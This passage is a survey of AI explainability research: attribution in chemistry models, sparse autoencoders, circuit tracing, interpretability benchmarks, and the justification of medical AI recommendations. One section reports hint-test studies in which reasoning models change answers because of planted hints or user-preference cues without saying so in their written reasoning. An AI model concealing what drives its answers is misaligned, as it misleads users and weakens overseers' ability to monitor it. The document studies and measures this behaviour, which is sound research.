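They scored the attributions by the chance that a randomly chosen atom belonging to the rule ranks above a randomly chosen atom that doesn't, and called this the attribution AUC. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. For groups that had to be absent, they reversed the signs of the attributions first. When several sets of atoms could satisfy a rule, they used the set that gave the highest score. The table shows six of the rules, with figures from the preprint, *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural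 Network Models for Chemistry* (2018). Model AUC is the ordinary AUC of the network's predictions.

| Rule | Graph convolution: model AUC | Graph convolution: attribution AUC | Message passing: model AUC | Message passing: attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Alcohol and no fluoride and no ether | 1.0 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
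| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Unbranched alkane and no ether and primary amine and carbonyl | 0.996 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

The networks classified nearly every test molecule correctly, but for the more complicated rules, integrated gradients often attributed the predictions to the wrong atoms. Either the attributions were inaccurate, or the networks had learned something other than the rule.

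To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues altered molecules at the places where the attributions looked wrong. One molecule had the required amine, ether and phenyl, and the network gave it a 0.97 probability of binding, but the attribution assigned some of the credit to irrelevant atoms in its rings. They changed those atoms and moved the amine one carbon further away. The new molecule still satisfied the rule, but the predicted probability dropped to 0.20. For another rule, changing a double bond in an irrelevant carbonyl group to a single bond lowered the predicted probability from 0.97 to 0.018. They found at least one such failure for every rule whose attribution AUC was not high.

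The networks had therefore learned spurious correlations. Even a large database contains only some of the possible molecules, and certain fragments tend to occur together in it. A network can use an accompanying fragment in place of the correct one, and testing it on molecules from the same database won't reveal the error. The researchers confirmed this with a test set about 5,000 times larger, made by adding or removing one or two atoms or bonds in almost every chemically valid way. The networks' AUC fell for nearly all the rules, though usually only slightly.

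That small fall is also evidence for the attributions. Failures were generally rare among the altered molecules, but the researchers found them after inspecting only a few molecules by hand. Still, they assumed that integrated gradients was faithful, and successful attacks don't show how often its scores were right.

They also applied the method to a real protein, ADRB2. A plausible hypothesis was that molecules bind to it if they have a benzene ring joined by a two-carbon chain to a charged amine. The researchers relabelled an existing dataset according to this hypothesis, which gave 934 binding molecules and 14,290 others. The trained network had a model AUC of 1.0 but an attribution AUC of 0.11, far worse than guessing. The attributions consistently highlighted only the charged amine. When the researchers altered a molecule so that it no longer fitted the hypothesis, the network still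 gave it a 0.995 probability of binding. They recommend this check before anyone uses a dataset to learn how binding works, because chemists have little reason to trust what a network learns about an unknown rule if it can't learn a known one from the same molecules.

When a model makes a correct prediction for the wrong reason, researchers call it the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective is a similar example. In chemistry, the effect extends beyond invented rules and neural networks. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) also found accurate predictions with misplaced attributions in simpler models, including logistic regression. According to *A Small Step Toward Generalizability*,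 earlier studies had shown that many networks meant to predict how a drug fits a protein can identify which drugs bind from features of the drug alone.

### The same methods on newer benchmarks

A low score on a planted rule can come from a fault in the model or in the attribution method. McCloskey and colleagues found faults in their models. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, wanted to find faults in the methods, so they first checked that their models had learned the rules. They used 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks, such as detecting boron, finding an indole (a type of double ring), and deciding whether a molecule has more than four rings. When they replaced the boron atoms with carbon, their best network stopped predicting boron. The same check worked for phosphorus, halogens and indoles, but less clearly for a set of 480 more complex patterns, and they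 did not run it on the two tasks about ring size and ring count. The network also recognised simple patterns in random arrangements of atoms that no chemist could make.

They scored each attribution method on molecules with and without the pattern. The pattern's atoms should rank above the others when it is present. When it is absent, no atom should stand out, and the score is the share of molecules in which none did. The table gives results for atom attributions, averaged over the tasks.

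| Method | Kind | Pattern present (ranking AUC) | Pattern absent (share with no atom standing out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Gradient | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Shapley value sampling | Perturbation | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| FastDnX | Surrogate | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| SubgraphX | Search for influential fragments | 0.74 | 0.94 |

Gradients and Shapley values are fairly good at locating a pattern that is present. Integrated gradients shows no advantage over plain gradients, despite its more careful derivation. When no pattern is present, it still makes some atoms stand out in about 60% of molecules, and a chemist could easily mistake those atoms for the reason behind the prediction. The second column needs some caution, because a method that gave every atom the same score would get 1.0 and be useless. A network may also respond more strongly to some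 atoms than to others even when none belongs to the pattern, and a gradient that shows this is an accurate description of the network.

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) avoid the second difficulty by taking the right answer from the model's behaviour instead of the rule. They remove one component, such as the wings of an artificial bird, and treat the change in the model's output as that component's true importance. The original artificial-bird images include training examples with parts missing, so the altered images resemble ones the model was trained on. They tested nine methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations.

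Their standard favours one definition of importance, though. In the two-feature example, removing A causes a drop of 0.60 and removing B a drop of 0.30, a ratio of two to one. The Shapley values are 0.50 and 0.20, a ratio of five to two. Even exact Shapley values would therefore lose marks, because they measure importance slightly differently.

Researchers have begun to run similar checks on language models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the output up or down. In the part of the study that used a linear classifier, the classifier's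 weights indicated direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

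## The inside of language models and the reasoning they write

A feature attribution ranks the inputs a prediction depended on, but it doesn't show what the model did with them. People often want to know a language model's intermediate steps, and nobody can read these from billions of weights the way the chemist reads the 1.5 for a nitro group. Researchers can instead break the model's internal activity into parts and test which ones produce an output, or they can read the reasoning that many models now write before they answer. Testing the internal activity is slow, and its clearest successes are on small tasks. Reading the reasoning is quick, but a model can write a sensible argument for an answer it reached in some other way.

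### Turning activity into features

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Every token passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of artificial neurons processes the result. At any point, the model represents a token as a list of numbers, called activations. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

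A sparse autoencoder tries to undo that mixing. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations x of the first. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version as

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first line expands the activations into a longer list h, in which each entry is a candidate feature, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The second line rebuilds the activations from those features. The training objective penalises errors in the rebuilt version and adds λ times the sum of the entries in h, so every active feature raises the total.

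Suppose x is (3, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild it from two features, as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 4λ. If it has a single feature in the direction (0.95, 0.32), it can rebuild x almost exactly as 3.16 × (0.95, 0.32), and the penalty falls to 3.16λ. Training therefore favours features that match directions the model often uses. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Michael Jordan and other celebrities".

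An autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately without learning useful features. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could give every activation its own feature, which would allow perfect reconstruction but explain nothing about the activations. Learned features can also have arbitrary gaps. For example, a feature for tokens that begin with S might respond to only 95% of them because narrower features respond to the rest instead.

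### Tracing a circuit and testing it

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for tracing how features affect one another, which a list of features doesn't show. The method uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict the output of a block of neurons, so that its features can stand in for the block. Replacing all the blocks this way gives a "replacement model". For a single prompt, the researchers also fix the attention heads' behaviour at its original values and add a correction for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The result matches the original model's output exactly, and the influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight.

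Researchers draw the influences between a model's features as a graph, remove the parts that barely affect the output, group similar features by hand, and state a hypothesis. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths. One computes the approximate sum, with features for values near 92. Another computes the last digit, 5, from a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Later features combine the two results into 95.

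To test the hypothesis, the researchers returned to the original model and set groups of features to the negative of their usual values. When they did this to the features for the final 6, the final-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The experiment supports the separate paths, but it doesn't reveal a simple rule for what the model adds when one digit is suppressed. The answer 98 would fit 9 + 9 in the last column, but suppressing the final 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give 92.

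The numerical scores for this method depend on how much help the replacement model gets. Without the corrections, the largest one built for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers had restricted the test to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy ones. With the corrections, the outputs match by construction, so the score has to measure how much of the graph runs through features and how much through unexplained error. Ameisen and colleagues call this completeness, and it falls as they simplify the graph. These are their figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

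| Features and other nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A reader can take in 27 nodes far more easily than 236, but the smaller graph leaves out much more of the computation.

They switched off one feature in the original model and compared the effect on another feature with the influence shown in the graph, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. When they changed features in both models, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A single arrow between neighbouring features is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of arrows.

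The method also omits some steps because it takes the attention heads' behaviour as given. For example, the model answers B when asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that responds to tokens after "(b)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. People also do much of the labelling by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates part of this work with language models, though its test covered one model and 15 reference graphs.

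### Scoring circuits on common tasks

Researchers who choose their own case studies may choose ones that suit their method. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore sets the same tasks for everyone. In one task, a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and the method has to find the circuit, the set of components and connections that produce the answer.

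The tester keeps the circuit running normally and gives everything outside it the values it would have on a contrasting input. If the circuit does the work, the answer should survive. The score is

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is how strongly the output favours the correct answer over the contrasting one, N is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every part replaced. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything replaced and 4 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3/4, or 0.75. A large circuit will usually score well, so the benchmark repeats the test for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections and averages the distance from 1. Zero is the best possible result. These are some of the averages for Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta:

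| Method | Names in a sentence | Arithmetic | Multiple-choice questions about colours | Harder school science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of connections | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients on connections | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Gradient estimate on whole components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Similarity of signals, without intervention | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.76 |

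The best methods find small circuits that reproduce nearly all of the behaviour on the two much-studied tasks, but they do less well on science questions. Integrated gradients, which often credited the wrong atoms in molecules, is among the strongest methods here. Even a circuit with a good score may not be the only one that fits the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, and the best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which new entries improved several scores, though there was often little left to gain in how closely circuits reproduced the behaviour. On the colour questions, the best result for the small model Qwen-2.5 went from 0.05 to 0.04, where lower is better.

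The other half of the benchmark tests whether researchers have correctly located a particular concept inside a model. Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and someone proposes a set of features that hold the carry. The tester runs the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, but sets those features to their values from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the proposal is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. In the best layer of Llama-3.1, this worked 65% of the time for features that researchers had trained to fit the carrying hypothesis, 58% for a selection of raw neurons and 55% for sparse autoencoder features. Across the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found that autoencoder features were no better than neurons, although they are meant to be an improvement. The study tested only a few publicly available autoencoders.

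### Whether a better autoencoder can be recognised

Developers had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild activations with few active features. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and ran eight tests on them. In one test, a language model writes a description of a feature, then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. Another checks whether changing some features can make the model under study place Paris in Japan while still giving the city's language as French.

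The designs ranked differently on different tests. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations slightly less well than some others but did best on five of the eight tests. Making the autoencoders larger improved reconstruction and the descriptions but made most designs worse at separating concepts.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, then checked the reliability of tests for sparse autoencoders. Since nobody knows a language model's true features, he used artificial data with 16,384 known features, from *SynthSAEBench* by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026). He also reran each test on an unchanged autoencoder and tracked the scores during training. Two tests of how cleanly features separate concepts failed several of these checks. At some settings, their scores fell during training, which would imply that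 an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. One test's scores varied by about 23% between reruns on the same autoencoder.

Those two tests are among the five that Matryoshka had led, so fewer results now support its advantage. The audit also undermines comparisons between similar designs. Chanin trained four close variants three times each, and on several tests a different variant scored best each time. The most reliable test checked whether a few features were enough to classify text, and it used 113 datasets, up from five in an older version.

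### Training the model to have small circuits

Because language models are hard to interpret after training, some researchers have trained models designed to be easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, which involved choosing between two possible next tokens, they removed as much of the model as they could while it could still do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

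One task is to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The full circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and an attention head carries the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. When the researchers fixed everything outside their circuits at its average value, the models still did the tasks. Removing only the circuits severely damaged performance.

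The researchers' better evidence is that they correctly predicted a failure. A model decided whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. This goes further than reproducing known behaviour, because the researchers used the circuit to predict what would happen on inputs they hadn't used to find it.

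These results come from three circuits that the researchers chose partly because they looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run. Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and expect such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the approach to single weights and finds that many of them can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

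### The hint test

Researchers can read a model's written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, without an autoencoder. To test whether the reasoning is faithful, they can ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. They keep the cases in which the answer changes to B and count how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

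Suppose a tester does this with 200 questions, the hint changes 80 answers, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 32 of those cases. The disclosure rate is 32/80, or 40%. In the other 48 cases, or 24% of all the questions, the model followed the hint without mentioning it in its reasoning. The two percentages can rank models differently, because a model that rarely follows hints will have few such cases even if it never mentions a hint.

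Chance can also distort the result, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. If repeating the questions without a hint moves 10 answers to B, then about 10 of the 80 changes may have nothing to do with the hint, and in those cases the model had no influence to disclose. Leaving them out would raise the rate to 32/70, or 46%.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this kind of test in 2025 and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. A larger test, published in August 2026 by Gema, Rajani and colleagues in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, shows that the rate also depends on where the hint appears. They tested 15 open-weight models, including the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 5,000 prompts containing a clue about the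 user, such as the user's politics. One scenario concerned a county vote on resettling refugees. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in a document supposedly fetched by a software tool, and it was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

Gema and colleagues required the reasoning to record a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference, which is a stricter standard than a mention. On all 15 models, the reasoning recorded such a decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when the user supplied it, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The difference between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Silent agreement with the clue, as a share of all cases counted, was 3 to 21 points higher for clues from tools. More reasoning reduced silent agreement in OpenAI's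 two GPT-OSS models but had no clear effect in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The absolute rates are less certain than these comparisons. A language model judged every piece of reasoning, and a second judge found more disclosure in all 15 models but reproduced the main differences. Answers agreed with the clue in only 43% to 58% of cases. A case counted only if the same model had avoided a firm position without the clue, but a model that ignored the clue and picked a side could still agree with it about half the time. Some of the agreement in cases where the reasoning didn't mention the clue may therefore be coincidence.

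Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, with nothing planted in them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions, such as a model answering yes to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?" and giving a different argument each time. Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after such a change, the model may not have depended on the part that was changed.

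The hint test can show that reasoning left something out, but a model that mentions every hint may still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. The test also becomes less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores hints leaves no cases to count. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and quotes Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said the company had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now publish some results but use different measures, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests.

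### Predicting a model from its explanation

Mayne and colleagues propose judging an explanation by what a reader can do with it. Their test resembles the ones in which people predicted a simple model's output, except that other language models make the predictions. A model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Five other models see that answer and a second patient who differs in at most two respects, and predict what the first model will say about the second patient. They do this with and without the explanation. The score is

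gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations increased accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, equal to a gain of 11% to 36.5%. The average gain ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Perfect scores were impossible because models don't always answer the same question the same way. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was about 78%, and the measured gain was 36%.

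This result is compatible with the failures in the hint tests. A model may write that the patient's age was decisive, which helps a reader predict its answer in the next case, and still leave out that a hint changed its answer. But an explanation might also help simply because it is sensible, regardless of which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by substituting explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer.

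| Models | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanation was better than another model's, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the advantage is only about 2 to 4 points, and most of the explanations' benefit came from information that another capable model could have supplied after seeing the question and answer.

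Depending on the model, 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which contradicted its explanation.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* made a similar comparison with both people and language models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too. By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that open-ended explanations of model behaviour from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors, which ranged from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8. After further training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones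 less accurate, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The paper suggests that the different tasks may explain the disagreement. Mayne and colleagues used yes-or-no questions about cases with a short list of features, where an explanation only has to identify the features that mattered.

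## Grounds for accepting an answer

A person can know exactly what a program computed and still have no reason to accept the result. Medical researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that helped doctors set doses of digitalis. The drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but an effective dose is close to a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive to it.

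### The reasons missing from the code

*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes a program that advised doctors on digitalis doses and could translate its own code into English. In one translated rule, the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10 or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously. The program could also print a trace of what it had done for a particular patient. One trace showed that it had set the factor to 0.67 because the patient had myxedema, a thyroid condition, but listed this among several bookkeeping steps that would only puzzle a doctor. Both kinds of account were accurate, but neither explained why high calcium called for less digitalis.

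In 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and say their questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to explain that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The programmers knew such reasons when they wrote the code, but the program could work without containing them. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing why it calls for baking powder.

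To solve this, Swartout had a computer write the advisor and record its reasons. The system, XPLAIN, had two stores of medical knowledge. Its domain model held facts, such as that high calcium and too much digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a dangerous disturbance called ventricular fibrillation. Its domain principles held methods, such as giving less of a drug to a patient with a condition that can cause the same danger as the drug.

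An automatic programmer, a program that writes other programs, broke the goal of administering digitalis into smaller goals until it reached steps a computer could execute. One of these goals was to anticipate toxicity. The principle about shared dangers applied to this goal, so the automatic programmer searched the domain model for conditions that matched the principle. It found conditions including high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a check and a dose reduction for each. It stored all these decisions in a tree.

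When the finished advisor prompted the doctor for a patient's potassium level, the doctor could type "why?". XPLAIN then found the current step in the tree and reported the goal above it, the facts that had matched the principle, and the action that followed. The doctor learned that low potassium and digitalis both make the same disturbance more likely, so the advisor reduces the dose when potassium is low.

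This justification was also faithful, because the automatic programmer had used those facts to write the step. Training a neural network leaves no comparable record. XPLAIN's reasons, however, could be no better than the facts in its domain model, and the sample explanations support a reduction but do not show why the factor should be 0.75. Swartout's 1981 evidence that the explanations had improved consists of these samples and includes no trial with doctors.

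### Justification to a patient

XPLAIN's explanations did not need to defend the goal of avoiding ventricular fibrillation, but other medical choices depend on what the patient wants. For this reason, *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) distinguishes three senses of justification. A belief is epistemically justified if the person holding it has good evidence for it or formed it in a reliable way. A decision is normatively justified if it fits the relevant values. Interpersonal justification means making the reasons for a decision available to another person, so that he or she can see why they support it.

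The main example is Alice, who has advanced cancer and only months to live. She wants to survive until her granddaughter's birth in six months. Her doctor, Bob, would have chosen chemotherapy, but an algorithm designed to maximise quality-adjusted life years, which count a year of poor health as less than a year of good health, recommends palliative care. Bob can't say how the algorithm reached its recommendation, but he follows it because studies have found that its recommendations lead to better outcomes on average than doctors' unaided judgement.

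The studies give Bob some epistemic justification, but they don't show that palliative care is right for Alice, who might accept a good deal of discomfort to live until the birth. Bob also can't dismiss the recommendation because the algorithm's aim differs from hers. It may reflect a prediction that chemotherapy would cause more pain than she could bear, or that it wouldn't keep her alive that long, and in either case palliative care might suit her. If Bob defers to the algorithm without knowing the reason for its recommendation, he risks imposing a choice that conflicts with her values, and if he ignores it, he gets no benefit from it.

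A patient may need more than a correct decision from a source she trusts. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a doctor who has known a patient for thirty years, chooses the treatment that fits her values, and only tells her to trust him. She has good reason to believe him, but he has still made the decision for her. She needs to see how the treatment serves what she cares about. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that developers could inform an algorithm about things like a granddaughter's birth through a preference questionnaire short enough to use.

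Their argument about transparency uses another cancer patient, Hal. An algorithm recommends palliative care for him, and LIME shows that the algorithm gave great weight to his playing badminton, because palliative care tended to be the better choice for badminton players in the training data. Hal can't tell whether playing badminton indicates something medically relevant or reflects a bias in the data. Palliative care is in fact the better choice for him, but he might reject it because the algorithm's reason looks silly. So an accurate account of the computation is not enough to justify the recommendation.

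Now suppose someone points out that chemotherapy would give Hal six more months but cause nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite. Hal loves food and doesn't want to spend his last months that way. He now has a good reason to choose palliative care, although the algorithm never used that reason, so transparency isn't necessary either. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that a second AI could produce such arguments for whatever the first one recommends. The doctor would check the medical claims and the patient would check the values. In Alice's case, the argument might be that chemotherapy would give her only six more months, with moderate discomfort. Alice could reply that she wants those six months, and she and Bob would reject the recommendation.

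They also consider the objection that patients might feel alienated if they learned that a recommendation came from an irrelevant fact. They reply that it would be irrational to reject a decision for that reason when there are good grounds for accepting it. People do not stop opposing slavery when they discover that someone else opposes it for bad reasons.

The reply works if Hal and his doctor can check the new argument themselves. If they have to take part of it on trust, the badminton matters again, because it weakens the recommendation as evidence that palliative care is best. They then have to rely entirely on the second AI's argument, and that AI would have looked for an argument whatever the first one recommended. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) defines justification as telling users why they should accept a decision. A justification need have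 no connection to the model's logic and may work through persuasive argument. A system that can justify good decisions this way can probably justify bad ones too. The hospital also has a reason to care about badminton that Hal doesn't, since the same weighting will affect its other patients.

### Whether a good record is enough

Another view is that people don't need an argument for each answer if they have good reason to think the system is reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this view in *Grounds for Trust* for computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for anyone to check. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a simulation that gives true results most of the time. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso is likely to be followed by another if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

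Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of evidence for reliability. Researchers can verify that the software solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can check whether different models of the same system agree. They can consult the record of past successes and failures. They can also rely on expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own. The methods used to establish reliability must themselves be reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where this chain ends. They also offer no way to measure how much each kind of evidence contributes.

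*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the theory to machine learning and uses an example to show why accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016, Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had been convicted of crimes, or were wanted for them, from everyone else. They reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán nevertheless denies that its outputs are justified, because a model can predict well and still misrepresent its subject, as Ptolemy's model of the planets did. The random-label test shows that the two sets of photographs differed in some way the network could detect, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime.

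For a factual question such as whether a compound is mutagenic, a record of correct predictions on similar compounds is strong evidence, often better than a chemist's opinion of the model's reasoning. But the record has to come from conditions like those in which people will use the model, and the record of the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective did not. Even a perfect record of maximising quality-adjusted life years would not show whether Alice wants that. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that an algorithm may be reliable about the facts, so the disagreement is over decisions like hers.

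### Agreement with experts and experiments

The easiest way to measure justification is to compare a model's stated reasons with reasons an expert has marked. ERASER, a benchmark for language tasks, does this with passages of text, and the same comparison works for atoms. For example, an expert might mark five atoms as responsible for a compound's toxicity, and an attribution method might highlight four, including three of the expert's five.

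precision = 3/4 = 0.75

recall = 3/5 = 0.60

F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

Precision is the share of highlighted atoms that the expert also marked, recall is the share of the expert's atoms that the method highlighted, and F1 combines the two. An F1 score needs a baseline because a method can score above zero without distinguishing the expert's atoms from the others. For example, if the expert marked 5 of a molecule's 20 atoms, a method that highlights all 20 has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40.

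These scores measure plausibility, or how right an explanation looks to people, so an accurate attribution will score badly if the model used the wrong atoms. Experts can also disagree, or mark only one of several sufficient reasons. If a compound has two nitro groups and the expert marks one, a method that highlights the other will score zero, even though a chemist might accept its answer.

In toxicology, testers can check an explanation against chemical groups that chemists already associate with harm, instead of against one expert's markings. GNNExplainer passed a test of this kind when it picked out nitro and amino groups in mutagenic molecules. This standard depends less on one person's judgment, but it doesn't give researchers a known correct answer, as planting a rule in the data does, because a compound can contain a suspect group and be harmless, or be toxic for a reason chemists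 haven't identified.

Activity cliffs, which are pairs of nearly identical molecules that differ greatly in their measured effect, provide an experimental standard. Suppose two compounds differ only in one small group, and the first blocks a protein at a hundredth of the concentration that the second requires. The difference in potency must come from that group, perhaps through its effect on how the rest of the molecule fits the protein. A method that explains potency should therefore give the group more credit in the strong compound than in the weak one. If the credit for the group's atoms adds up to +0.30 in the strong compound and −0.05 in the weak one, the method has the direction right. The method's score is the share of pairs for which it gets the direction right, and guessing would get about half of them right.

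This test doesn't depend on opinions about which atoms should matter, but it tests the model and the attribution method together. If the model misses the cliff and predicts the same potency for both compounds, an attribution that describes the model correctly may show no difference between the groups and so fail the test.

### Support from cited sources

Language models often justify an answer by citing documents. Researchers can score these citations without knowing how the model produced the answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that the cited sources fully support, so an answer with ten factual statements, seven of them fully supported, has a recall of 0.70. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. If the same answer has twelve citations and nine of them do this, its precision is 0.75. A model can raise its recall by citing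 many documents, but its precision will fall if most of them are irrelevant.

A person or another language model has to judge whether each source supports the statement, and the source itself may be wrong. A perfect score therefore shows that the answer agrees with its sources, but not that it is true. It also does not show that the model used those sources, because the model could have found them after choosing an answer.

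Recent experiments suggest that citations can help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that link a chatbot's claims about data to the steps of the analysis behind them. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, with these citations than with no explanation. The citations also made incorrect claims less convincing than the underlying code did, presumably because the steps were easier to read. The experiments found no clear advantage over code for correct claims.

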